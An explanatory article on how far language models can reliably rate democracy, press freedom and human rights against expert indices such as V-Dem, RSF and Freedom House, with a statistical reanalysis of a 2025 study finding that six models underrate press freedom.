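# Can language models rate democracy and human rights? Their reliability, their effect on public trust, and the validation they need

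## How countries are rated, and how a language model produces a rating

Every year, several research projects and advocacy organisations publish scores for how democratic the world's countries are, how free their press is and how far people there enjoy basic rights. Most of these scores come from specialists who answer a fixed list of questions about each country. A published set of such scores is called an expert index. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone can also ask a large language model (LLM) to rate a country. LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, are systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The model returns a number within seconds, usually with reasons, but a reader cannot tell from the number alone how it was produced.

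### A question with no directly observable answer

Anyone can check some of the facts about press freedom in the Philippines, but these don't settle how free the press is. The constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of the press. Yet a court convicted the journalist Frenchie Mae Cumpio in a terrorism case that, according to an investigation by Reporters Without Borders (RSF, 2026), contained no tangible evidence. RSF bases its *World Press Freedom Index* on a definition of press freedom as the ability of journalists to choose, produce and spread news in the public interest without political, economic, legal or social interference, and without threats to their safety. Nobody can observe this ability directly. An editor who drops a story for fear of a lawsuit leaves no public record, and neither does a reporter who never proposes the story. A country where intimidation is very effective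 may therefore have few arrests to count.

Most of what people mean by democracy presents the same difficulty. V-Dem's *Methodology* notes that it is easy to observe whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive, but only someone who knows the country well can assess how far it does so in practice. Social scientists call quantities that can't be observed directly "latent".

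The question is still meaningful. Freedom House's *FAQ* acknowledges that measuring freedom is "not an exact science" but adds that people in North Korea are clearly less free than people in Finland. Few people would dispute that or need an index to know it. Countries in between are harder to rate, such as the Philippines, which is 114th of 180 countries in RSF's 2026 ranking.

### Three expert indices and their users

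Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, turns country experts' answers into democracy scores. V-Dem's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists more than 4,200 experts, over 600 indicators and indices, and 202 country units, some with data back to 1789. An indicator is one question, such as whether the media are biased against the opposition, answered on a fixed scale. Research assistants code factual indicators, such as the length of a presidential term, while experts code those that require judgement. Typically five experts code each country and year, and V-Dem expects them to disagree.

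V-Dem combines the experts' answers using a measurement model, a statistical model that estimates how strict and how consistent each rater is. Strictness is hard to estimate if every expert rates only one country, since a low mark could mean a strict rater or a bad government. Some experts therefore rate several countries, and some also rate short descriptions of hypothetical cases. An expert who gives a low mark to a hypothetical case that others place in the middle is probably strict, and the model corrects for this. Each published estimate comes with a range that has a 68 per cent probability of containing the true value under the model, and the range is generally wider when the experts disagree more.

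The World Press Freedom Index (WPFI) is RSF's yearly score from 0 to 100 for 180 countries, where higher means freer. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 2024 edition is calculated. Journalists, researchers, academics and human rights defenders answer 117 questions in five categories: 33 political, 25 legal, 25 economic, 22 sociocultural and 12 on safety. The overall score is the simple average of the five category scores, so one safety question affects the total more than one political question. About a fifteenth of a country's score comes from a count of abuses against journalists and media outlets. RSF publishes the category scores but not the scores on individual questions, which limits how closely anyone can compare a model's answers with the experts'.

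RSF also sorts countries into bands: good (above 85), satisfactory (70 to 85), problematic (55 to 70), difficult (40 to 55) and very serious (below 40). The Philippines scored 46.79 in 2026, which puts it in the "difficult" band. The 2026 edition was the first in which more than half of all countries fell into the bottom two bands.

Freedom House, a US non-profit organisation, has published its survey *Freedom in the World* since 1973. For the latest edition, 134 analysts assessed 195 countries and 13 territories, proposing 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions (Freedom House, 2026). They gave more weight to practice than to law, then defended their proposals in meetings with staff and a panel drawn from 28 expert advisers. Analysts start from the previous year's score and typically change it only if events in the country warrant it. The totals for political rights and for civil liberties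 together determine whether a country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Freedom House says some subjectivity is unavoidable, and political scientists still disagree about how much experts' leanings affect such indices.

These scores are widely used outside universities. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) compiles Freedom House, V-Dem and two other indices for members of the US Congress. The dashboards of the SDG Index's *Press Freedom Index* use RSF's score to track progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, with 90 as the long-term target. All three indices also feed into the World Bank's *Voice and Accountability* score, which affects aid. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government agency, makes scorecards for poorer countries. Under its rules for fiscal year 2026 (MCC, 2025), a country cannot pass its scorecard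 without scoring above 25 on "Personal Freedom", a rescaled version of that World Bank score. Governments therefore have a reason to want better ratings. V-Dem cites this incentive, along with the danger its experts may face in repressive countries, as a reason for keeping them anonymous.

### How a model arrives at a score

During the first and longest stage of a language model's training, the developer adjusts billions of numerical parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Whatever the model can produce about the Philippine press comes from this training, not from a table of countries that someone filled in after deliberation. The relevant documents include news stories, reports by advocacy groups, encyclopaedia articles, government statements, forum arguments and, very likely, pages that publish the expert indices.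 A country with a large English-language press produces far more of this material than a small country whose press has been silenced.

Developers then tune the model on human preferences. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This tuning affects whether the model gives a number at all, how much it hedges and what tone it takes towards governments. It is a weak check on the number's accuracy, because someone comparing "47 out of 100" with "62 out of 100" for the Philippines can judge which answer reads better but has no quick way to find out which is closer to the truth.

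When a user asks a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one, appends it and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model assigns option *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the probability of that option at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

Suppose a question about government influence on editors has three possible answers, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at a temperature of 1. At 0.8 the probabilities become about 65, 28 and 7 per cent, and at 0.2 about 97, 3 and close to 0. So at 0.8, the setting that Loaiza and colleagues used, roughly one run in three would still give a less probable answer. A person who asks once sees only one answer, with no sign that others were possible.

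The wording of the question, the order of the answer options and the language can all change the probabilities themselves. Zhou and Zhang (2024), cited by Loaiza and colleagues, found that bilingual GPT models portrayed China more favourably when prompted in Chinese than in English. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer and add the text of the pages they find to the input, so the rating depends heavily on which pages the search engine ranks first. If the first result is RSF's own country page, the chatbot may simply repeat RSF's expert rating. Developers also replace their models every few months, so any finding about "ChatGPT" holds for the version and settings tested, at the time of the test.

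### Recall tasks and reading tasks

Researchers test models in two quite different set-ups. In one, a recall task, the model gets only a country's name and answers from what it learned in training. Loaiza and colleagues ran a recall task in early 2025. They used RSF's questions, which mention no country (one asks what influence the government has on the editorial board of media), and added only an instruction to answer for a specific country. With 117 questions and 180 countries, this came to 21,060 prompts per model. They then repeated the survey twice for 22 countries with the answer options in random order, which did not significantly change the results.

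In a reading task, the model is given a document and rates what it describes. For example, it might read an annual human rights report on one country and grade how widespread torture was that year. A reader can check the answer against the text, and the model relies less on what it learned in training. But the rating can be no better than the document, so if the report omits abuses, even a perfect reading will miss them.

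Recall tasks suffer more than reading tasks from contamination, the presence of the benchmark's own scores in a model's training data. RSF's rankings are widely available online. A model that reproduces them from memory will agree closely with the experts, but we can infer little from this agreement about how it would rate a country after a coup last month, or a province that no index covers. Reading tasks can also be contaminated, since the training data may include both a well-known report and the scores that researchers later gave it. Web search makes a recall task more like a reading task, except that nobody has vetted the documents.

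The purpose of a rating matters as much as the set-up. A student who wants an impression of whether the Philippine press is free asks a chatbot once, in everyday words, and may remember only "not very". A researcher, an official or a company's risk analyst who wants data would ask thousands of fixed questions, average the answers and use the result in a regression or a decision. Averaging removes much of the random noise present in the student's single answer, but it does not remove an error that runs in the same direction every time, and that error carries over into everything built on the data.

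### Reliability, validity and the size of the error

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. A count of jailed journalists, for example, is reliable because two careful people counting separately will get nearly the same number. But it can still be a poor measure of press freedom, because a country where nobody dares to publish criticism may have hardly anyone to jail. Similarly, a language model run at a temperature near zero may return the same score a hundred times in a row even if that score is wrong.

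The rating gap, a simple measure of error, is the model's score for a country minus the expert score. A negative gap means the model rates the country more harshly than the experts do. Using the expert score as the reference point is a choice, and it is debatable where the experts are unsure.

Many comparisons report a correlation instead, which can be high even when the model's scores are far from the experts'. In this invented example, a model scores each of three countries exactly 17 points below the experts, which is close to the average gap that Loaiza and colleagues measured for some models. The example uses RSF's categories.

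| Country | Expert score | Expert category | Model score | Model category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arland | 88 | Good | 71 | Satisfactory |
| Belmora | 75 | Satisfactory | 58 | Problematic |
| Corvenia | 60 | Problematic | 43 | Difficult |

The usual correlation coefficient compares how far each country's score is from the average of its column. The experts' average is 74.3, and the three countries' scores are 13.7 above it, 0.7 above it and 14.3 below it. The model's average is 57.3, and its scores differ from that average by the same amounts. The correlation is therefore 1, the highest possible value, even though the model put every country in the wrong category.

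Compression does not lower the correlation either. A model that computed its score as 20 plus half the expert score would give 64, 57.5 and 50. The correlation would still be 1, but Arland and Corvenia would look much more alike than the experts think they are. Measures of absolute agreement detect both problems. The simplest is the average size of the gap between the two sets of scores, which is 17 points in the first case. Another is the concordance coefficient, proposed by the statistician Lawrence Lin in 1989, which equals 1 only if the two sets are identical. For the table above it is about 0.48.

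How much a constant shift matters depends on how the scores are used. It doesn't change a ranking, but it can push a country below a fixed threshold. V-Dem warns that its index scores mean something only in comparison with other scores in the same index, so for V-Dem a model would have to get the order of countries and the distances between them right. MCC's scorecard uses both relative and fixed tests. On most of its 22 indicators, a country passes by beating the median of its income group, and the same countries would still pass if every score fell by 17 points. Personal Freedom has a fixed pass mark of 25, so a country at 40 would drop to 23 and fail both that indicator and the whole scorecard. MCC takes its figures from the World Bank, not a chatbot, but the arithmetic would be the same for any source.

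This raises three questions that call for different kinds of evidence. The first is whether language models' ratings are accurate, both in the scores they give and in the order in which they rank countries. The second is whether their errors affect institutional trust, which surveys measure as people's confidence in bodies such as the press, courts, parliament and government. That effect can depend on how many people hear and believe an error, as well as on its size. The third is what validation a researcher or an official would need before using a model's rating as a measurement.

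## How far expert ratings can serve as the standard

A rating gap is the difference between a language model's score and an expert score, so an error in the expert score looks like an error in the model. V-Dem's scores are the easiest to check because V-Dem releases its experts' individual answers and its method for combining them. Political scientists have used this material to debate whether the experts have become too pessimistic. The debate is unresolved, which limits what anyone can conclude when a model and an index disagree.

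### From several answers to one score

V-Dem asks experts to rate how free a country is from political killings, meaning killings by the state or its agents, without due process of law, to eliminate political opponents. The scale runs from 0, where such killings are systematic, to 4, where there are none. A 2 means that they happen "occasionally", and a 3 that there are "a few isolated cases". Two experts who know the same facts can easily disagree about whether a country should get a 2 or a 3. They may also know different facts, since many governments hide such killings.

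Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, treat each answer as the product of two steps. The expert first forms an impression of the country's true level, *z*, on a continuous scale centred near 0. This impression is off by some amount, and σ stands for the typical size of that expert's errors. The expert then turns the impression into one of the five answers using personal cut-off points, or thresholds. If *a* is the expert's threshold just below a given answer and *b* the one just above it, the probability of that answer is

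P = *F*((*b* − *z*)/σ) − *F*((*a* − *z*)/σ),

where *F*(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of *x*.

Suppose that three experts rate a country whose true level is 0.5. The first two make equally small errors, but one is strict and the other lenient. The third is as strict as the first but much less consistent. (The differences between them are larger than V-Dem expects among real experts on one country.)

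| Expert | Thresholds | σ | Answer 0 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% |
| Lenient | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Erratic | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

The strict expert will probably answer 2 and the lenient one 3, although they see the country the same way. A project that averaged the two answers would publish 2.5. If the strict expert then retired and a second lenient one took over, the average would rise to 3 even though the country had not changed. V-Dem's measurement model instead estimates each expert's thresholds and typical error, and looks for the values of *z* that best fit all the answers together. A 2 from the strict expert and a 3 from the lenient one both fit a level of 0.5. The erratic expert's answers would be almost as likely at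 many other levels, so the model gives them less weight.

Experts on the same country usually rate the same long run of years, so it is fairly easy to see which of them are strict. Comparisons across countries rely on the experts who rate several countries and on the hypothetical cases that V-Dem has included in every survey round since 2016. Often close to 80 per cent of returning experts rate these cases. The measurement model also assumes that experts on one country tend to have similar thresholds, so information about the few who rated other countries helps to estimate their colleagues' thresholds too.

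Where such links are sparse, the estimate stays close to an average of the experts' answers and does not correct for differences in how strictly they rate. Pemstein and colleagues call this a weakness, but the usual alternative, which starts every country at the middle of the scale, was worse. When they used it, the Netherlands' estimate for freedom from political killings dropped in 2013–2014, even though that was the only period when all the experts rating the country agreed there were none.

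For each country and year, the calculation produces 1,800 plausible values of *z*. V-Dem publishes their median and a 68 per cent range. That range is only about half as wide as the 95 per cent ranges social scientists more often use, so a language model's answer just outside it is weak evidence of a mistake.

The overall democracy scores also depend on how the components are combined. V-Dem builds its Electoral Democracy Index from five components: freedom of association, clean elections, freedom of expression, elected officials and suffrage. The index is halfway between a weighted average of the five and their product, so weakness in one component also reduces the value of the others. A country with 0.8 on every component has an average of 0.8 and a product of 0.33, so its index score is 0.56. V-Dem reports that scores from several other formulas correlate with the official ones at 0.94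 to 0.99 but have different averages. If a language model agreed with the experts on all five components and answered 0.8 when asked how democratic the country's elections and institutions were overall, it would look 0.24 too generous. Comparing ratings on individual questions avoids this problem.

### The dispute over gloomier experts

If all of a country's experts became stricter and raised every threshold in the equation above by the same amount *d*, each term would change from (*b* − *z*)/σ to (*b* + *d* − *z*)/σ. A fall of *d* in the country's true level would produce the same change. V-Dem's measurement model gives each expert one set of thresholds for all years, so it would record the experts' growing strictness as a decline in democracy.

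In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Little and Meng argued that a shift in experts' judgement probably explains some of the recent fall in democracy ratings. The global averages of V-Dem and Freedom House, which both depend on that judgement, had fallen modestly over the previous decade. Little and Meng then collected indicators that need much less judgement. Ruling parties had lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. The winners' share of votes in presidential elections and of seats in legislatures had, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit made a serious attempt to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail had risen since about 2000, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008. An average of 12 of these indicators, excluding the press figures,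 was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been.

Little and Meng considered two explanations for the discrepancy. Experts may have become stricter, because news coverage of democratic decline has grown and because a belief in worldwide decline may affect how they see the countries they rate. Alternatively, leaders may have switched to subtler methods that experts can detect but simple counts miss. Little and Meng think the first explanation accounts for at least part of the discrepancy. They argue that if leaders were getting better at subtle manipulation, those leaders should be winning more elections, and they are not. They acknowledge that unpopular governments might now need manipulation just to win as often as before, but they knew of no evidence for this.

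Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, several of whom lead V-Dem, replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They first criticised the 12-indicator average, which gives China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017 because only four of the indicators cover China, and a country can easily get full marks on all four. The average also rates 1980 as Turkey's best year, although the army staged a coup that year. Little and Meng had warned against using the average to rate single countries, so these examples only slightly weaken their argument. Missing data is a more serious problem for their argument because it affects the global trend. Many of the indicators are more often missing for less democratic countries and for countries where democracy is declining. However, Knutsen and colleagues established this using V-Dem's scores, which are the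 scores in dispute.

They also object that coding supposedly factual indicators takes more judgement than the label suggests. In an election dataset that Little and Meng used, two people coding the same case agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, and only 58 per cent on the indicator with the least agreement.

Knutsen and colleagues then looked for signs in V-Dem's data that experts had grown more pessimistic. If all experts had become stricter, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, the Electoral Democracy Index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. Questions about freedom of expression and censorship showed declines more often than questions about elections. These results are good evidence against a uniform shift in experts' standards, but weaker evidence against a shift that mainly affects certain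 questions or countries that are often in the news.

Another test used the fact that V-Dem lets experts revise their old scores, since an expert who had become gloomier might decide that earlier scores were too generous. Fewer than 1.4 per cent of experts changed their scores for any question in 2019 or later, and those who did showed no tendency to lower them. This doesn't rule out much, because an expert can score new years more harshly without revising old ones. Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all of a country's experts became stricter in the same years, the measurement model probably couldn't correct for it. Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, welcomed the tests but pointed out that none directly tests the bias they had proposed.

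In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues estimated how much talk of democratic decline might have influenced expert ratings. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each index from 26 observable features, such as vote shares and changes of government. They used only data from before 2000, when such talk was rare and can hardly have influenced the experts. They then compared the model's predictions for 2000 to 2022 with the published scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

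| Global average | V-Dem, published | V-Dem, predicted | Freedom House, published | Freedom House, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.586 | 0.607 |
| 2012 | 0.531 | 0.533 | 0.565 | 0.633 |
| 2017 | 0.521 | 0.553 | 0.555 | 0.652 |
| 2022 | 0.494 | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.641 |

The predictions for V-Dem also decline, but later and within the margin of error. By 2022 the published average was 0.048 below the prediction for V-Dem and 0.115 below it for Freedom House. Freedom House reworded several questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23 around its 2006 edition, and Weitzel and colleagues suggest that such changes may explain the divergence. Their method cannot show whether the experts or the model is right about any remaining gap. If governments have learned to weaken courts and newspapers while holding regular elections, a model trained on the twentieth century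 would not detect it, and the experts' lower scores would be correct.

### An experiment on V-Dem's experts

Little and Meng hypothesise that experts who believe democracy is declining worldwide rate their own countries lower as a result. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tried to test this directly in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, a V-Dem working paper. They added a short survey to V-Dem's 2024 questionnaire, and 334 experts, about 20 per cent of those eligible, completed it. The survey asked how democracy had changed over the past decade, both worldwide and in the expert's main country. It also asked whether restaurants in that country had got better or worse, a question that has little to do with democracy.

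Of the experts surveyed, 88 per cent thought that democracy had declined worldwide, and 68 per cent expected further decline over the next decade. Those who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about their own country. This correlation does not show which belief causes the other, since an expert who watches one country deteriorate may generalise from it to the world.

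To separate the two, Marquardt and colleagues randomised the order of the questions. About half of the experts answered the question about the world first, which prompted them to think about global decline before they judged their own country. The others started with their own country. The results are on a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial improvement).

| Question | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
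|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in own country | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants in own country | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about the world first had no statistically significant effect on the experts' view of democracy at home, but it did make them less positive about restaurants. Marquardt and colleagues infer that experts can distinguish global from local trends within their own subject. The data support this only weakly, because the two effects do not differ significantly from each other. The survey was also too small to detect a subtle effect. If the true difference were 0.05, a study of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. The experiment is also a poor test of how years of news about democratic decline affect experts, because both groups had already lived through that news and the question order gave them no new information.

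The paper also compares experts' beliefs with the scores they had given. Across the questions that make up V-Dem's liberal democracy index, experts' scores for their own country fell by 0.03 on average between 2012 and 2023, on a scale where a fall from the top answer to the bottom would be 1. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world recorded somewhat larger declines, even after controlling for differences between countries and questions. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that global pessimism plays "a minor role at most". This seems right for any single country, because differences between countries and questions are far larger.

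The study is less reassuring about the global average. Its regression implies that an expert who saw no worldwide trend would have recorded a change about 0.03 higher than the average expert did, a difference as large as the average decline itself. This is only a correlation, and may reflect experts who are right about their own country and generalise from it. Still, the study does not rule out a bias large enough to matter for a decline this small.

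### What a gap between a model and the experts can show

*Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) compares two language models' ratings with those of V-Dem's experts. It calls the gap between them a "difference" rather than an error because nobody knows the true value. This caution matters most for countries where the experts disagree among themselves, which are also where the models differed most from the experts.

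The Philippines is one of the countries whose record since 2000 looks better in Weitzel and colleagues' predictions than in V-Dem's scores. If a language model rated it more favourably than V-Dem does, its rating might leave out intimidation that only specialists hear about, or the experts might be too pessimistic. The gap would be the same either way, so finding out which explanation is right takes evidence from outside both the model and the index, such as court records or interviews with reporters.

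Agreement between experts and a language model can also mislead, because comparing their scores does not reveal errors they share. Suppose a country's true score is 60 out of 100, but alarming news coverage leads both the experts and the model to give it 55. The gap between their scores is zero, though both are wrong. A second model that was unaffected by the coverage and answered 60 would appear 5 points too lenient.

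Experts and language models are likely to share errors because they learn from some of the same text. Little and Meng found that *New York Times* articles mentioning democratic backsliding or erosion increased sharply in the 2010s, as did academic work on the subject. Experts read such material, and developers train language models on text of this kind, along with V-Dem's reports and the experts' own books and articles. Weidmann and colleagues used V-Dem scores published after their models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised those scores. But they could still have learned from earlier editions and from the experts' writing. This argument is based on how training works, and nobody has yet measured the size of the effect. Still, a language model cannot settle the dispute between V-Dem and its critics, because if it reported that democracy was declining, it might only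 be repeating the view in dispute.

The amount in dispute is small, at least for V-Dem. Weitzel and colleagues found a difference of 0.048 for 2022, or about 5 points on a 100-point scale. A bias of that size could explain why a model seems 5 points too lenient, but not why some models rated press freedom roughly 17 points more harshly than the experts, as Loaiza and colleagues found. However, Loaiza and colleagues used RSF's index as their benchmark, and outsiders cannot repeat Knutsen and colleagues' tests on RSF's respondents because RSF does not publish even the scores for individual questions.

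## Comparison with experts on press freedom in 180 countries

The gaps of about 17 points come from a study in which six language models answered RSF's own survey for 180 countries. Loaiza and colleagues posted it online on 22 June 2025, and it seems to have no revised or journal version. They found that the models rated press freedom lower than RSF's experts did in almost every country, that the gap was widest for the freest countries, and that most models rated their developer's home country more favourably than others. The evidence for a general gap is good. The other two results depend heavily on the method of analysis, and some of the paper's numbers contradict each other.

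### How the models took the survey

The six models were GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 from the United States, DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B from China, Mistral Large from France, and Falcon-180B from the United Arab Emirates. Their responses date from January and February 2025, and their developers have since replaced all six models.

Each prompt named a country and asked one of RSF's questions, such as whether the broadcast licensing process in Cameroon is transparent. The options for that question were "Yes, completely", "Yes, somewhat", "No opinion", "Not very" and "No, not at all", and the model had to reply with a single letter. The best answer scored 100 points and the worst 0, with the others evenly spaced between them, so "No opinion" scored 50, the same as a middling answer. The paper does not report how often the models chose it.

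Loaiza and colleagues did not test other wordings because they wanted to imitate an ordinary user, but few ordinary users would demand a one-letter reply. This format also prevented the models from setting out the evidence before giving a rating, so the results describe only their immediate answers. The same model might have given a different rating in a longer answer.

### Lower scores almost everywhere

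All six models gave lower scores than RSF on average. The averages below leave out each developer's home country.

| Model | Countries rated below RSF | Average gap, 180 countries | Average gap, two reshuffled runs, 22 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 97% | −16.8 | −18.9, −18.7 |
| Gemini | 96% | −16.8 | −23.9, −23.9 |
| Falcon | 89% | −16.6 | −14.8, −14.5 |
| Qwen | 93% | −16.0 | −11.6, −11.0 |
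| Mistral | 87% | −11.9 | −16.6, −16.5 |
| DeepSeek | 71% | −5.6 | −10.2, −9.2 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 71 to 93 per cent of countries, which leaves out ChatGPT and Gemini. On a question with five options, each step is worth 25 points, so a model that picked the next-worse answer on two questions out of three would have a gap of about 17 points.

The two reshuffled runs agree to within about a point, so random variation in single answers hardly affects a model's average. They differ more from the full run, with Gemini looking 7 points harsher and Qwen about 5 points milder. Some of this difference may be due to the choice of 22 countries, and a run on the same countries with the original answer order would show how much. The appendix may contain such a run, but its text and column headings are inconsistent about which run it is.

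It is also unclear whether the models answered multiple-choice or open-ended prompts in the full run. The paper mentions both but describes only the multiple-choice ones, and an appendix table labels the main results "open-ended". Another appendix table, also labelled open-ended, has different results for the same countries. Its regression lines imply an average gap of about −13 for DeepSeek instead of −6, and −23 for Gemini instead of −17. The two sets of results differ by up to 8 points for the same model. Every model is below the experts in both sets, but the model with the smallest gap is different.

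Some of the general gap may reflect how models use the answer options, since the survey doesn't define the line between "somewhat" and "not very". Newer models also give low ratings on a different subject. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four newer models to predict how acceptable people in 90 societies find everyday behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in various situations. The predictions were below the survey averages by 4 to 13 per cent of the scale's length. Timing may also matter a little, because the prompts named no year and Loaiza and colleagues compared the answers with RSF's 2024 edition. RSF's average has since fallen to the lowest in the index's history, according to RSF (2026).

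The models' scores also omit RSF's count of attacks on journalists and media outlets, which makes up a third of the safety score. Loaiza and colleagues expect that including it would have lowered the models' scores further, but this is doubtful for safe countries. If the experts' answers put a country's safety at 80 and it has no recorded attacks, a perfect score on the count would raise its safety score to about 87 and its total by 1.3 points. A model that matched every expert answer would then appear to underrate the country by 1.3 points. The effect is small, and Loaiza and colleagues report that their results hold without the safety category.

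### How much depends on RSF's index

Loaiza and colleagues name their reliance on a single index as a limitation. Other indices would probably put countries in a similar order. Ruohonen (2021), in *Reassessing Measures for Press Freedom*, compared eight measures from RSF, Freedom House and V-Dem for 147 countries and concluded that researchers could use any of them interchangeably. This may go too far. When Solis and Waggoner (2020), in *Measuring Media Freedom*, repeated a well-known study of media freedom and natural resource wealth using their own measure, which combined ten indicators, the original results did not hold.

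Another index could rank countries in the same order as RSF but score each one 14 points lower, and the models' average gap from that index would be close to zero.

RSF's scores also contain some random error. About ten people per country answer its survey, RSF told the Indian news site Newslaundry (Rajpurohit 2023, *Press freedom index*). The government of India, which ranked 161st that year, has called the sample very small and the method opaque. RSF keeps the individual answers private, so outsiders cannot work out how much the respondents agree, or whether the models differ from them on a few questions or on all of them.

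### Whether free countries are underrated more

Loaiza and colleagues fitted a straight line relating each country's rating gap to its expert score. With all six models pooled, the slope was −0.251, so a country the experts rate 10 points higher has, on average, a gap about 2.5 points more negative. They call this paradoxical because the models seem harshest on the countries where the press is freest.

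The slope follows from a simpler fact about the two sets of scores. Let *L* be the model's score and *W* the expert score, and suppose that

*L* = *a* + *bW* + error.

Subtracting *W* from both sides gives the rating gap:

*L* − *W* = *a* + (*b* − 1)*W* + error.

The slope of the gap is *b* − 1, which is negative whenever the model's score rises by less than one point for each extra point from the experts. Here *b* is 0.749. The six average gaps in the main results have a mean of −13.9, and the paper's regressions imply an average expert score of about 56, so *a* is close to zero.

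| Expert score | Predicted model score | Gap | Gap as a share of the expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 67.5 | −22.5 | 25% |
| 56 | 42.0 | −14.0 | 25% |
| 30 | 22.6 | −7.4 | 25% |

On average, the models give a country about three quarters of its expert score, so the gap in points is largest for free countries, which have the highest expert scores.

Several ordinary mechanisms could produce such a line. If a model always chose the answer one step worse than the experts' answer, it would score a country 25 points lower on each five-option question, except where the experts had already chosen the worst answer, which happens more often for repressive countries. A model that pulled every country's score towards the middle would have a similar effect. "No opinion" answers do this, because they lower a free country's score and raise a repressive one's.

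Random error in the expert scores also makes the slope negative, even if the model treats all countries alike. A country with a very high published score is more likely than others to have had errors in its favour, and a model that doesn't share those errors will score it lower relative to the experts. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, showed how misleading this can be with 200 pairs of blood pressure readings, one from the arm (the standard method) and one from the finger. The difference between the readings, finger minus arm, had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading and +0.44 with the finger reading, so the direction of the trend depended on which reading the difference was plotted against. They recommend comparing the difference with the average of the two readings instead.

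The size of this effect depends on the reliability of the expert scores, *r*, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between countries. Let *c* be the number of points the model's score rises per point of real press freedom. If the model's errors are unrelated to the experts', *b* = *cr*, and the slope of the gap is *cr* − 1. With a reliability of 0.9 and no compression (*c* = 1), the slope would be −0.1, which is 40 per cent of the slope that Loaiza and colleagues found. To produce the full slope at that reliability, *c* would have to be 0.749/0.9, or 0.83.

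| Reliability of expert scores | Slope with no compression | Value of *c* needed for a slope of −0.251 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| 0.83 | −0.17 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.00 |

Nobody has published the reliability of RSF's current index. Becker and Vlad (2015), in *Methodological Issues in Measuring Media Freedom In A Global Context*, reported correlations for 2002 to 2008, before RSF changed its method in 2022. RSF's scores correlated at 0.94 on average from one year to the next and at 0.83 with Freedom House's press freedom scores. As estimates of reliability, 0.94 may be too high because the same errors can recur every year, and 0.83 may be too low because the two organisations measure slightly different things. If reliability is between 0.83 and 0.94, random error explains between a quarter and two thirds of the slope.

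### What the published figures imply for each model

Loaiza and colleagues also fitted a separate line for each of the six models, using the five category scores for each country. These scores probably contain more random error than the overall scores. The six slopes average −0.34, which is steeper than the pooled slope. If the pooled regression used overall scores, as the paper's wording suggests, the greater random error in the category scores would tend to produce this difference.

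The regression tables label the explanatory variable as the models' scores, but the paper's equation uses the experts' scores. The equation is almost certainly right. Each model's regression line and average gap together imply a mean of about 56 for this variable. That fits the expert scores, which are the same for every model, but not the models' own averages, which range from roughly 40 to 51.

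It is then possible to work out how widely each model spreads its scores compared with the experts. If *R*² is the share of the variation in the gap that the line explains, the ratio of the two spreads (standard deviations) is

√((*b* − 1)²/*R*² − 1 + 2*b*).

For DeepSeek, *b* is 0.823 and *R*² is 0.0705, so the ratio is √(0.444 − 1 + 1.646), or 1.04. Dividing *b* by this ratio gives the correlation with the experts, 0.79. The same figures give the slope that Bland and Altman's method would have produced.

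| Model | Slope against expert score | Correlation with experts | Spread relative to experts | Slope against average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.18 | 0.79 | 1.04 | +0.05 |
| ChatGPT | −0.19 | 0.76 | 1.06 | +0.07 |
| Mistral | −0.32 | 0.73 | 0.93 | −0.08 |
| Gemini | −0.33 | 0.64 | 1.06 | +0.07 |
| Qwen | −0.36 | 0.64 | 1.01 | +0.01 |
| Falcon | −0.67 | 0.40 | 0.82 | −0.28 |

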